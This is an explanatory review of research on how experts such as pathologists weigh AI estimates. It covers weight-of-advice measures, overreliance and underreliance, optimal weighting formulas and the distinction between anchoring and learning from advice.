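# Anchoring, weight on advice and overreliance when experts receive AI estimates

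## How advice-taking experiments work

In advice-taking experiments, researchers study how people revise a judgment after learning someone else's. For decades the advice came mostly from other people. Many newer experiments use an AI system's output instead, and some have professionals such as doctors make the decision. Hospitals and other organisations usually keep a human expert responsible for the final decision, partly so that someone can catch the AI's errors. Experts may be less able to catch those errors once they have seen the AI's estimate, so it matters how much the estimate changes their judgment and how much it should.

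Suppose a pathologist looks at a tissue slide and estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour cells. An AI system estimates 60%. The pathologist looks again and settles on 50%, having moved ten of the twenty percentage points between the two estimates. Most experiments start by measuring the size of this move. Whether the move was wise depends on how accurate the pathologist and the AI usually are, which can't be determined from these three estimates alone.

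Researchers call the sequence of first estimate, advice and final estimate the judge-advisor system, and trace it to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The judge is whoever makes the final estimate, and the advisor can be a person, a group or an algorithm.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran a typical version. Twenty-seven undergraduates, each alone in a laboratory room, estimated 60 airline distances between European Union capitals. For each pair, a student typed an estimate, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7, saw the advisor's estimate, and then gave a second estimate and confidence rating. The five most accurate students won cinema vouchers. The students believed that their advisor had ranked seventh out of 100 earlier participants.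 In fact, a program produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's own first estimate by between 5% and 75%. This gave the researchers exact control over the gap between estimate and advice, but the advice carried no information about the real distance. Such an experiment can therefore show how people respond to an advisor they believe is good, but not whether listening to a good advisor makes their estimates more accurate.

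### The weight of advice and its faults

The usual measure is the weight of advice, or WOA:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}}$$

For the pathologist this is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Researchers have to drop those cases, even though the expert has learned that the AI agrees with them. The ratio is also unstable when the two numbers are close. If the pathologist says 40, the AI says 42 and the final estimate is 45, the weight is 5 / 2 = 2.5. The same five-point move after advice of 60 would give a weight of 0.25. The 2.5 more likely reflects a second look at the slide than strong reliance on the AI.

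Many researchers therefore clip the values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Clipping keeps extreme values from dominating an average, but it can also hide behaviour that researchers want to study. Suppose two experts both start at 40 and see advice of 60. One distrusts the AI and drops to 30, a weight of −0.5, while the other overshoots to 80, a weight of 2. After clipping they score 0 and 1, and their average of 0.5 is the same as for two experts who each move to 50.

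A normalised variant uses absolute distances to keep values between 0 and 1. It divides the distance from first to final estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance from final estimate to advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used it in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of 28 pathology experts, and acknowledge that it discards the direction of the change. An expert who drops from 40 to 30 after seeing an AI estimate of 60 scores 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, as if they had moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate.

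According to Schultze and colleagues, under 5% of values in earlier studies fell outside the 0-to-1 range. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) tested how much the repairs changed the results of a forecasting game with 69 participants. They tried four minimum gaps between first estimate and advice, with and without clipping, and the average weight on one AI source was 0.38 or 0.39 every time. The repairs are therefore often harmless, but readers can only know this when researchers report the check.

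However the scores are clipped, the same average weight can also result from different patterns of response. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model advice taking as a mixture of three responses: keeping one's estimate, adopting the advice, and choosing a value in between. An average of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved three tenths of the way, or from three who adopted the advice and seven who ignored it. If the advice is badly wrong, three people in the second group will be badly wrong too, compared with none in the first. Individual scores do seem to reflect something stable about the person. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, found them highly reliable in existing data, so someone who relies on advice for some questions tends to do so for others.

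### Regression instead of ratios

The main alternative to the ratio is a regression, which predicts the final estimate from the first estimate and the advice across many cases at once:

$$\text{final} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{first} + b_2 \cdot \text{advice} + \text{error}$$

Here b₂ serves as the weight of advice. Some researchers drop b₀ and force the two weights to sum to 1, which makes the equation a rearranged version of the WOA formula with an error term. The equation does not produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend a form that also lets the weight vary from person to person.

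Ratios and regressions can give quite different results from the same data. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, averaging the ratios gave weights of about 0.38 for advice labelled "enterprise AI", 0.41 for "personal AI" and 0.44 for a human expert. The pooled regression gave 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, so enterprise AI went from the lowest weight to the highest. The results differ because the regression weight is an average of the individual ratios in which each ratio counts in proportion to the square of the gap between first estimate and advice. Suppose the gap is 2 in one case and the judge keeps the first estimate, while in another the gap is 20 and the judge moves 10 towards the advice. The plain average of the ratios is 0.25. The regression gives (2 × 0 + 20 × 10) / (2² + 20²), or about 0.50, because the second case counts 100 times as much as the first. Neither is the "true" weight, and weights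 are hard to compare between studies that summarised their data differently.

Regression also has a problem when the judge and advisor work from the same information, as a pathologist and an AI do when they examine the same image. Their estimates then tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their influences.

### Three designs

In the classic design, judges make a first estimate, receive advice, and then give a final estimate. The first estimate serves as a baseline, which lets researchers measure how far each person moves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, describes this two-stage procedure as standard in recent studies of human-AI decisions.

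Other experiments show the advice from the start, much like software that displays its estimate when a case opens. Without a first estimate, researchers can't calculate how much weight each person gave the advice, but they can compare groups. If experts without the AI average 40 on a slide and experts who see an AI estimate of 60 average 50, the advice moved the group average halfway, but the comparison doesn't show which members it moved. Researchers can also measure how close final estimates are to the advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, did this with students who estimated the calories in various foods while looking at six other people's estimates. In one study, the students first wrote down their own estimate, which replaced one of the six, and in another they did not. The average error was almost the same, at 76.2 and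 76.0 calories. This is probably because people who know what they are estimating form their own estimate even when nobody asks for it. An expert who sees the AI's estimate first may do so too, but the researcher has no record of it.

The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues falls between these designs. The experts first estimated tumour cell percentages on 20 images unaided, which gave each of them a baseline, but they did not estimate the same images with the AI's prediction until two weeks later. People who judge the same image twice rarely give the same number, and the normalised measure counts any change as reliance, so an expert who ignored the AI would still score above zero. The regression only partly avoids this problem, because an expert's second reading and the AI's prediction will correlate if both track the true percentage, even when neither influenced the other. The study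 did not include a second unaided reading, which would have shown how much of the change came from the experts' own inconsistency.

In the third design, participants make a choice, such as whether a tumour is present, instead of an estimate. A choice cannot move partway towards the advice, so researchers count how many decisions match the advice or change after it. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. It is a poor measure of influence, because an expert who would have agreed with the AI on 80 of 100 cases anyway scores 80% without relying on it. The switch fraction is how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. It is most informative when the first decision and the advice differ, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance cannot be inferred when they agree.

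Researchers can turn a percentage into a choice by adding a threshold, but scoring the choice may give a different result from scoring the percentage. Rosbach and colleagues also marked each estimate as right or wrong by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for DNA sequencing. Under that scoring, moving from 27% to 23% counts as a reversal, while moving from 70% to 30% counts as no change.

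### Overreliance and underreliance

With choices, the definitions apply to single cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses a scheme with four outcomes, all of them cases in which the first decision and the advice differ and one of them is right:

| First decision | AI advice | Judge switches | Judge keeps first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |
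| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Underreliance |

To get rates, researchers divide the number of errors by the number of opportunities to make them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only cases where the user's first decision differed from the AI's. Its overreliance rate is how often the user switched to the AI's answer when the AI was wrong, and its underreliance rate is how often the user did not switch to it when the AI was right. In a task with three or more possible answers, a user may switch from one wrong answer to another suggested by the AI. *Adjust for Trust* counts this as overreliance, but the table does not include this case.

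Some researchers measure neither rate and only test whether people with AI advice do better than people without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this approach as outcome-oriented. Employers often want to know the result of this comparison. But experts with AI advice can outperform those without it and still make many errors by following the advice, as long as it prevents more errors than it causes.

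For numerical estimates, overreliance can also be defined by comparing the average weight on advice with a benchmark. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive one in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. If the judge and advisor make independent errors and neither tends to err high or low, the best weight on the advice is the judge's error variance (their average squared error) divided by the sum of both error variances. That weight is 0.5 if they are equally accurate, and 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75 if the judge's variance is three times the advisor's. An average weight above the benchmark is overreliance, and one below it is underreliance. The pathologist's weight of 0.5 would be right in the first case and too low in the second.

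The single-case and average definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the true share of tumour cells on the slide was 42%. The pathologist's first estimate was two points off and the final one eight points off, so following the AI did harm in this case. But if the AI is generally more accurate than the pathologist, a weight of 0.5 was still too low as a policy. Even an expert who gives an AI exactly the right weight will be misled in some of the cases where it errs. Counting those cases helps measure the harm from the AI's errors, but it does not show that the expert should have trusted the AI less.

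### Experts and kinds of AI advice

Most of what psychologists know about advice comes from people who are not experts. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles from management and psychology, 82% of which included laboratory experiments. The judges in these experiments are typically students and lay people who answer general questions within minutes. Managers and chief executives appear mainly in field studies, where researchers usually ask them afterwards whose advice they sought and so cannot calculate weight of advice. The review left out applied research on medical, legal and financial advice, where more professionals take part, so it understates how often researchers have studied professionals.

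An expert here is someone who makes the kind of estimate being studied as part of their work, so a pathologist guessing airline distances would count as a lay person. Rosbach and colleagues recruited trained pathology experts for a routine pathology task, with experience ranging from under five years to over fifteen.

"AI advice" covers at least three things. The simplest is a model's numerical prediction. Rosbach and colleagues used a working image-analysis model that identified tumour cells and other cells and calculated the percentage of tumour cells. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the experts faced the kind of mistakes real software makes. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, the researchers fixed the numbers beforehand and attached labels to them, without using an AI to produce the advice. This gives tight control, but the results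 show how people respond to a labelled number and provide only limited evidence of how they handle a real system's errors.

A chatbot gives an answer with reasons, and the user can question it. An expert may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its figure, or keep their own figure for a new reason, and weight of advice reflects only the figure. Some chatbot studies do not measure how people use particular recommendations. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a language-model chat interface with a graphical dashboard for industrial tasks, and measures how willing participants say they would be to rely on the system for later decisions. Stated willingness may be a poor predictor of what someone does when the system gives a wrong answer.

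An AI agent finds the data, chooses a method and produces an estimate itself. The expert who receives the estimate may never have formed a view, and most of the evidence they could use to check it also comes from the agent. To measure the weight of advice here, a researcher would have to ask for the expert's own estimate before the agent reports, or give the same task to other experts who work without an agent.

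## How far people move toward advice, and how far they should

People who receive advice usually move towards it, but less than halfway. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants in total. Many experiments tested several conditions, and across the resulting 346 average weights, participants moved 39% of the way to the advice. Someone who first said 40 and then saw advice of 60 would on average have settled on about 48. The advisors were usually people, so the weight given to advice from an AI may differ.

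How far participants moved depended mainly on what the researchers told them about the advisor. They moved 48% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested high quality, for example by calling the advisor an expert. They moved 37% when the description was neutral, such as "another participant", and 32% when it suggested low quality. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' country made no measurable difference. When the description was neutral, participants moved 35% of the way on questions with one correct answer and 55% on more subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts.

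These are all responses to descriptions, which may be wrong. Bailey and colleagues could code the actual accuracy of the advice for only 35% of the weights and left accuracy out of their main analysis, so their results don't show whether people listen enough to good advisors.

The 39% figure may also be too high, because the pattern of published results suggests that some experiments that found low weights were never published. It is a poor guide to any particular setting, because sampling error accounted for less than 1% of the variation among the 346 weights. The rest came from real differences between experiments and between conditions within the same experiment.

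### Keeping, adopting and compromising

The average of 39% combines cases in which people keep their own estimate, adopt the advice or compromise, the three responses in Himmelstein and Budescu's model. Soll and Larrick (2009) looked at individual responses in four experiments. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary, participants kept their own estimate or adopted the advice in close to half of the cases, averaged the two in about 20%, and gave them unequal weight in the rest. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three other data sets and found three separate peaks in each, one for each of the three responses.

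Compromise played a bigger role in a much larger analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same three-response model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies varied a lot, and in some, participants kept their own estimate more often than they compromised.

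These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies categorize compromises differently. Helmer and colleagues count any weight between 0 and 1 as a compromise, so a person who moves from 40 to 41 after advice of 60 has compromised. Soll and Larrick counted averaging separately from unequal weighting. Together, these two categories make up slightly over half of the responses, so compromise was the most common response in their data too. Many people therefore move partway toward advice, but few give it the same weight as their own estimate.

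Groups may also differ in how much they use advice because some compromise more often. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* compares Chinese and German participants on the same task. The Chinese participants used advice more, mainly because they averaged more often, but they still used less of it than they should have. Bailey and colleagues found no effect of individualism, but they compared countries across experiments that used different tasks, which could easily hide such a difference.

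### Why people favour their own estimate

Psychologists use the term "egocentric discounting" for the tendency to give advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. The term also implies that people do this because the competing estimate is their own. Yaniv and Kleinberger described the effect in 2000, and there are several explanations for it.

Yaniv later argued that people have access to the reasons for their own estimate but not to the reasons for the advisor's. *Seeking advice* calls this the informational asymmetry account. A pathologist who says 40% remembers which cells they counted and which part of the slide they left out. If the advisor gives only the number 60, the pathologist has no comparable details about how the advisor reached it. Bailey and colleagues support this account by citing experiments in which people took more advice when they knew little about the subject or found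 the question hard. But people who know less have good reason to rely more on others, so these experiments can't distinguish a bias from a sensible use of advice.

Another explanation is that people believe they are better than their advisors. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared this with the access-to-reasons account. Their participants tended to average when combining other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both situations. This suggests that people know how to average. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither explanation adequately accounts for the extra weight people give themselves.

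Fear of bad advice may also play a part. Bailey and colleagues were struck that participants gave neutral advisors only a little more weight than poor ones. Following Yaniv and Kleinberger, they suggest that people worry more about harm from bad advice than they value the benefit of good advice. If so, people will treat an unknown advisor much like a bad one.

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. Yaniv's early experiments suggested that people discount advice more the further away it is, but he had sorted the advice into only three distances. Schultze and colleagues used fifteen in their airline-distance experiment. Students ignored the closest advice about 80% of the time. As the gap grew, the weight rose steeply and then slowly declined. They found the same pattern when 31 other students estimated the calories in foods. They think that people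 see a nearby estimate as practically the same as their own. It makes people more confident, but gives them no reason to change their answer.

Ignoring advice close to one's own estimate does little harm to accuracy, because following it would hardly change the final estimate. Discounting distant advice can do more harm, though it is sometimes sensible, since a very distant estimate may result from a blunder such as a misplaced decimal point. But the blunder could just as well be the judge's own, and only someone who already favours their own estimate would always blame the advisor. Distance therefore helps predict when people will discount advice, but it doesn't explain why they favour their own estimates.

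The decline in percentage weight at large distances was also too small to protect the students from very wrong advice. They still moved further in absolute terms as the advice became more distant. A very wrong advisor would therefore have moved their estimates more than a slightly wrong one, at least up to the largest gap in these two experiments, 75% of the first estimate.

### The weight that minimises error

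We can say that people use too little advice only if we know how much they should use. Suppose an expert and an AI estimate the same quantity in many cases, and neither tends to err high or low. Let *h* be the expert's typical error, defined as the square root of the average squared error, and let *a* be the AI's. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and positive if the two tend to err in the same direction on the same cases.

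If the expert moves a share *w* of the way to the AI's estimate, the error of the final estimate is (1 − *w*) times the expert's error plus *w* times the AI's error. Squaring this and taking the average gives

$$E(w) = (1-w)^2h^2 + w^2a^2 + 2w(1-w)\,rha$$

This is a U-shaped curve in *w*, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

$$-2(1-w)h^2 + 2wa^2 + 2(1-2w)\,rha = 0$$

Solving for *w* gives the best weight:

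$$w = \frac{h^2 - rha}{h^2 + a^2 - 2rha}$$

When *r* is 0, this reduces to the benchmark that Bednarik and Schultze derived for independent errors. The table shows the typical error of the final estimate for an expert whose own typical error is 10.

| Weight on the AI | AI error 5, r = 0 | AI error 5, r = 0.5 | AI error 20, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep own estimate) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
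| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 16.1 |
| 1 (adopt the AI's) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| **Best weight** | **0.8** | **1** | **0.2** |

In the first column the AI's typical error is half the expert's, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight on the AI's estimate is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, which gives a typical error of 4.5. The AI's own error is 5, so the expert's estimate still helps despite being much less accurate. But an expert who averages the two estimates gets an error of 5.6, which is worse than adopting the AI's estimate. At a weight of 0.3, close to what people typically give, the error is 7.2, and the expert misses about half of the available improvement.

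The expert doesn't need to find the best weight exactly, because only large departures from it reduce accuracy much. Weights of 0.7 and 0.9 both give an error of 4.6, and any weight between 0.6 and 1 does at least as well as the AI alone. Bednarik and Schultze's equations show that, when errors are independent, averaging is worse than adopting the better estimate once one party's average squared error is more than three times the other's. The AI alone therefore beats the average if its typical error is less than about 58% of the expert's.

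In the second column, the AI is as accurate as before, but its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the expert's. The best weight is now (100 − 25) / (125 − 50) = 1. Including the expert's estimate no longer helps, because it is noisier than the AI's and cancels too little of the AI's error to make up for that. The best weight is 1 whenever *r* equals *a*/*h*.

With a still higher correlation, the best weight is above 1. At *r* = 0.8 it is 1.33, so if the expert estimates 40 and the AI estimates 60, the best estimate is about 67. This is because the expert and the AI tend to err in the same direction, and the expert's errors are larger. An expert estimate well below the AI's therefore suggests that both are too low. Few experts would think of moving past the AI's estimate, and doing so is safe only if they know the correlation well.

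The equations also show why it matters whether people choose one estimate or combine the two. An expert who gives the AI a weight of 0.8 in every case has a typical error of 4.5 in the first column. An expert who adopts the AI's estimate in 80% of cases and keeps their own in the other 20%, without being able to tell which is better, also has an average weight of 0.8. But their typical error is 6.3, which is worse than the AI alone. Errors in the two estimates can't cancel when the expert uses only one of them. An average weight can therefore match the benchmark exactly even when the individual decisions are poor.

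### Why 50% is not a general standard

Researchers often treat a weight of 50% as rational and describe anything lower as egocentric discounting. Bailey and colleagues, for example, contrast their 39% with the 50% that "is considered a rational adjustment". The formula does give 50% whenever the judge and advisor have equal typical errors, as long as the correlation is below 1. So 50% is a reasonable standard when the two are students from the same university and nobody knows which of them is better.

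The 50% rule isn't reasonable in general, as the last column of the table shows. There the AI's typical error is 20, so the best weight is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2. An expert who follows the 50% rule ends up with an error of 11.2 and would have done better to ignore the AI. A weight of 0.3 missed half of the possible improvement when the AI was good, but here it is close to ideal, though slightly too high. In their review of advice research, Kämmer and colleagues also call for better benchmarks.

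The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how accurate an advisor would have to be for a given weight to be right. If errors are independent, a weight of 39% is right for an advisor whose typical error is 25% larger than the judge's. People who give this weight to an equally good advisor are acting as if they were somewhat more accurate than the advisor, as we would expect if they think they are better judges. The weight of 32% that participants gave to "low quality" advisors would be right if those advisors' typical errors were about one and a half times the participants' own. It would be too much for a worse advisor, and people do sometimes move towards advice that carries no information at all. If the "high quality" advisors really had half the participants' error, the right weight for them was 80%, so the participants who came closest to the 50% standard, at 48%, were the furthest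 from the right weight. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that the rational weight for high-quality advice may be above 50%.

AI systems can have an even larger advantage. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests before it settles on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

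Nobody can average two diagnoses, so the formula doesn't apply directly. But the two rates limit how often the physician can be right when the physician and the AI disagree. Assume both rates hold for 100 of the hard cases. The AI is wrong in 17, so the physician alone can be right in at most 17. Even if the physician is right in all 17, the AI alone is right in 64, almost four times as many. If their errors were independent, the ratio would be nearly nine to one. A physician who can't tell these cases apart should switch to the AI's diagnosis whenever they disagree.

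It is less clear how far this carries over to hospitals. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, relays a criticism from TechCrunch that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whereas the physicians in the study were internists and general practitioners. A specialist's own diagnosis might deserve far more weight. The physicians' error rate also depended on their working conditions. Park reports 22% accuracy for physicians without reference materials, so access to textbooks and internet search raised accuracy by 14 percentage points. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Because the physicians worked without the AI, the comparison helps show how much weight they should give its advice, but not how much they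 would give it.

### Unknown accuracy, bias and private information

The formula requires three numbers that experts rarely know. Bednarik and Schultze calculated what happens when judges misjudge one of them, their own accuracy relative to the advisor's. When the expert's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 5, the expert's average squared error is four times the AI's. An expert who overrates themselves by underestimating that ratio threefold will think their squared error is only a third larger than the AI's. They will then give the AI a weight of 0.57 instead of 0.8, and their typical error will be 5.2, compared with 4.5 at the ideal weight and 5.6 from averaging. For this mistake alone to produce a weight of 0.3, they would have to underestimate the ratio more than ninefold.

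Bednarik and Schultze found that rough weighting generally beats averaging when the difference in ability is at least moderate and the judge has some idea of its size. Averaging is safer when the difference is small or hard to detect. An expert who has just started using an AI system, and has seen few of its results checked, may find the difference hard to detect even if the AI is much better.

People may also be slow to learn how good an advisor is. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) asked 307 people to guess the colour of a ball from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. Computerised advisors, each equally likely to be perfect or defective, suggested a colour. Defective advisors were right half the time. Because most of the balls were green, an advisor who said "green" was slightly more likely to be perfect.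 About half of the participants did not change their opinion of the advisor after hearing its advice, but participants generally followed the advice when they guessed.

In this experiment the mistake was small. With six green balls, hearing "green" from a single advisor should have raised the probability that the advisor was perfect from 50% to 55%, and hearing "blue" should have lowered it to 44%. The participants had no financial reason to report their beliefs carefully. Still, experts may be in a similar situation at work when nobody later establishes the true answer. They can then judge an AI only by whether its estimates seem plausible, which is weak evidence of its accuracy.

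The assumption that neither party errs high or low on average can also fail. If the AI's random error is still 5 but it reads 10 points too high on slides from one laboratory, its typical error on those slides is 11.2. If the expert's errors are independent of the AI's, the best weight on the AI's estimate then drops from 0.8 to 0.44, and the final estimate has a typical error of 7.5. Correcting the bias works much better than lowering the weight. An expert who knows about the bias can subtract 10 from the AI's estimate and give the corrected number a weight of 0.8, which brings the typical error back down to 4.5.

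If the expert and the AI share a bias, averaging their estimates won't remove it. If both are 10 points too high on average, a compromise between them will be too. People seem to be bad at noticing shared errors. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, had 299 students answer 15 estimation questions, some alone and some in pairs, before and after receiving advice. A pair has some reason to give advice less weight. If its joint estimate is as good as the average of two independent and equally accurate estimates, its average squared error is half that of one person, and the best weight on a single outside advisor is a third instead of a half.

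But two people have this advantage only if their errors differ. The researchers paired individual estimates at random and counted how often the two fell on opposite sides of the truth. For one group of questions this happened 49% of the time, about the rate expected from independent and unbiased estimates. For another it was 9%, and for a third, where almost everyone erred in the same direction, it was 1%. The pairs gave advice less weight than individuals did on all three groups of questions: 23% against 40% on the first, 22% against 34% on the second, and 27% against 39% on the third. They apparently assumed that working as a pair made their estimates more accurate even when both members erred in the same direction.

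The same could happen with an expert and an AI. If developers train a system on labels from pathologists who tend to overestimate tumour cells, the system will probably overestimate them too. A pathologist with the same habit will then often find the AI's estimates close to their own, and may take this as a sign that both are right.

Finally, the formula gives one weight for all cases, although experts often have information about a case that the AI lacks. Suppose 90% of slides are well stained and 10% are badly stained. The AI's typical error is 5 on the good slides and 20 on the bad ones, while the expert's is 10 on both, and their errors are independent. If the expert can't tell the slides apart, the best single weight on the AI's estimate is 0.62, with a typical error of 6.2. An expert who recognises the bad slides can use a weight of 0.8 for the good ones and 0.2 for the bad ones, which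 reduces the typical error to 5.1.

This only works if the expert can recognise them. Another expert might believe they can spot bad slides and give the AI a weight of 0.2 on a tenth of the slides, but pick those slides no better than at random. Their typical error would be 6.8, worse than if they had used the same weight throughout. A researcher could not distinguish the two experts by their weights alone, since both gave the AI 0.8 on most slides and 0.2 on the rest. The researcher would have to check whether the AI was less accurate on the slides where each expert distrusted it.

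## Anchoring on a number versus learning from it

An expert who moves toward an AI's estimate may have learned something from it. But people also move toward numbers that carry no information, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100, which they had rigged to stop at either 10 or 65 (retold in Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*). They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%.

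The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the estimates were 20 points apart, so the estimates shifted by 20 / 55, or 36%, of the difference between the numbers. That is close to the average weight of 39% that Bailey and colleagues found for advice, although the two figures come from different study designs. Because the wheel gave no information about the correct answer, its number should have received no weight, and the whole 36% is anchoring.

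Anchoring means moving further toward a number than the information it provides justifies. How much movement is justified depends on what the person has good reason to believe. If a developer falsely claims that its AI rarely errs, an expert who believes the claim will rely on the AI too much, but this is a reasonable response to false information. The expert is anchoring only if they move further toward the AI's estimate than the claim would justify if it were true.

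### Why a number might pull

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number, adjust away from it and stop too soon. Later researchers described the adjustment as a loop in which people check whether the number is plausible, move a little if it isn't, and repeat until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a pathologist would accept anything from 30% to 50% as the share of tumour cells on a slide. They would stop at 50% if they started from an AI estimate of 60%, and at 30% if they started from an estimate of 10%.

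Another explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. On this account, which Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues describe in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, people first consider whether the answer could equal the anchor. This brings to mind evidence that fits the anchor, and that evidence then influences their estimate. The pathologist would look for signs that 60% is right and so pay more attention to the dense clusters of tumour cells than to the areas without any.

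According to scale distortion theory, the number changes only how people use the response scale. The pathologist would have the same impression of the slide but express it as 50% instead of 40%. If this is right, an anchored expert may report a different number without changing their belief about the patient, whereas selective recall would change the belief itself.

The adjustment theory predicts that people with less time will stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was below a high number or above a low one. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after the high numbers, although the rivers in both sets were about equally long. Participants who had only two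 minutes for the whole task took about half as long as the others. The gap between their high-anchor and low-anchor estimates was 1,629 km, compared with 1,507 km for people without a time limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. In two of them, however, participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options, and the usual anchoring effect did not appear, so these two provide little evidence about whether time pressure makes anchoring stronger. Röseler and colleagues reject the idea that people adjust steadily in one direction and suggest that they may move back and forth. They also think earlier experiments refuted selective accessibility.

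*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* gives more support to adjustment. In this preregistered study of 1,968 people, anchors had a stronger effect on those under extra mental load, as expected if adjusting takes effort. The overall pattern fitted adjustment, or random noise in people's judgments, better than selective recall. But earlier findings about what strengthens or weakens anchoring have not replicated well. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to replicate a well-known 2006 study of adjustment. One failed and the other had mixed results, although anchoring itself was robust.

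*Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) suggests that people may anchor because stopping early is a rational use of limited time and mental effort. Removing the remaining bias may take more effort than it is worth, although this is harder to accept for a diagnosis than for a guess about a river.

### How large the effect is

Researchers agree more about whether anchoring exists than about what causes it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large for psychology and remains large after corrections for publication bias. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

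The strength of anchoring depends heavily on the type of number. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was random, measured a different kind of quantity, or appeared nearby without anyone asking for a comparison. A much larger replication of one study of such incidental numbers found no effect, according to *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. An AI's estimate has none of these features, because it concerns the same quantity the expert is estimating and is presented as a possible answer.

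But it is also informative, and so are many of the numbers in anchoring experiments. Someone who hears that a river is longer than 1,000 km should give a different estimate from someone who hears that it is shorter than 4,000 km. In another study by Röseler and colleagues, the anchors appeared as other participants' answers, so they were very similar to advice. The metastudy also found that less informative anchors had less effect. Part of the average effect of 0.825 may therefore be sensible inference, so we can't use that average to predict how much an AI's estimate will bias an expert.

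### The charge that experts anchor on AI

The argument that experts anchor on AI estimates has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts' estimates moved toward the AI's number.
2. They moved further than the information in that number warranted.
3. So the experts anchored on the AI's number.

Most studies of AI advice show only that experts' estimates changed in response to it. An average weight of 0.4 on the AI's estimate is evidence of such a change, as is a difference between the estimates of experts who saw the AI's estimate and those who didn't. To show that experts changed their estimates too much, researchers also need to know how much weight the AI's estimate deserved.

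Researchers sometimes argue instead that people with AI advice do worse than people without it in the cases where the AI is wrong. But this happens to anyone who uses advice, however sensibly. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases and an expert working alone is right in 60, and the expert's success rate is the same whether or not the AI is right. Of the 15 cases the AI gets wrong, the expert alone would get 9 right. An expert who always follows the AI gets all 15 wrong, but is right in 85 cases overall instead of 60.

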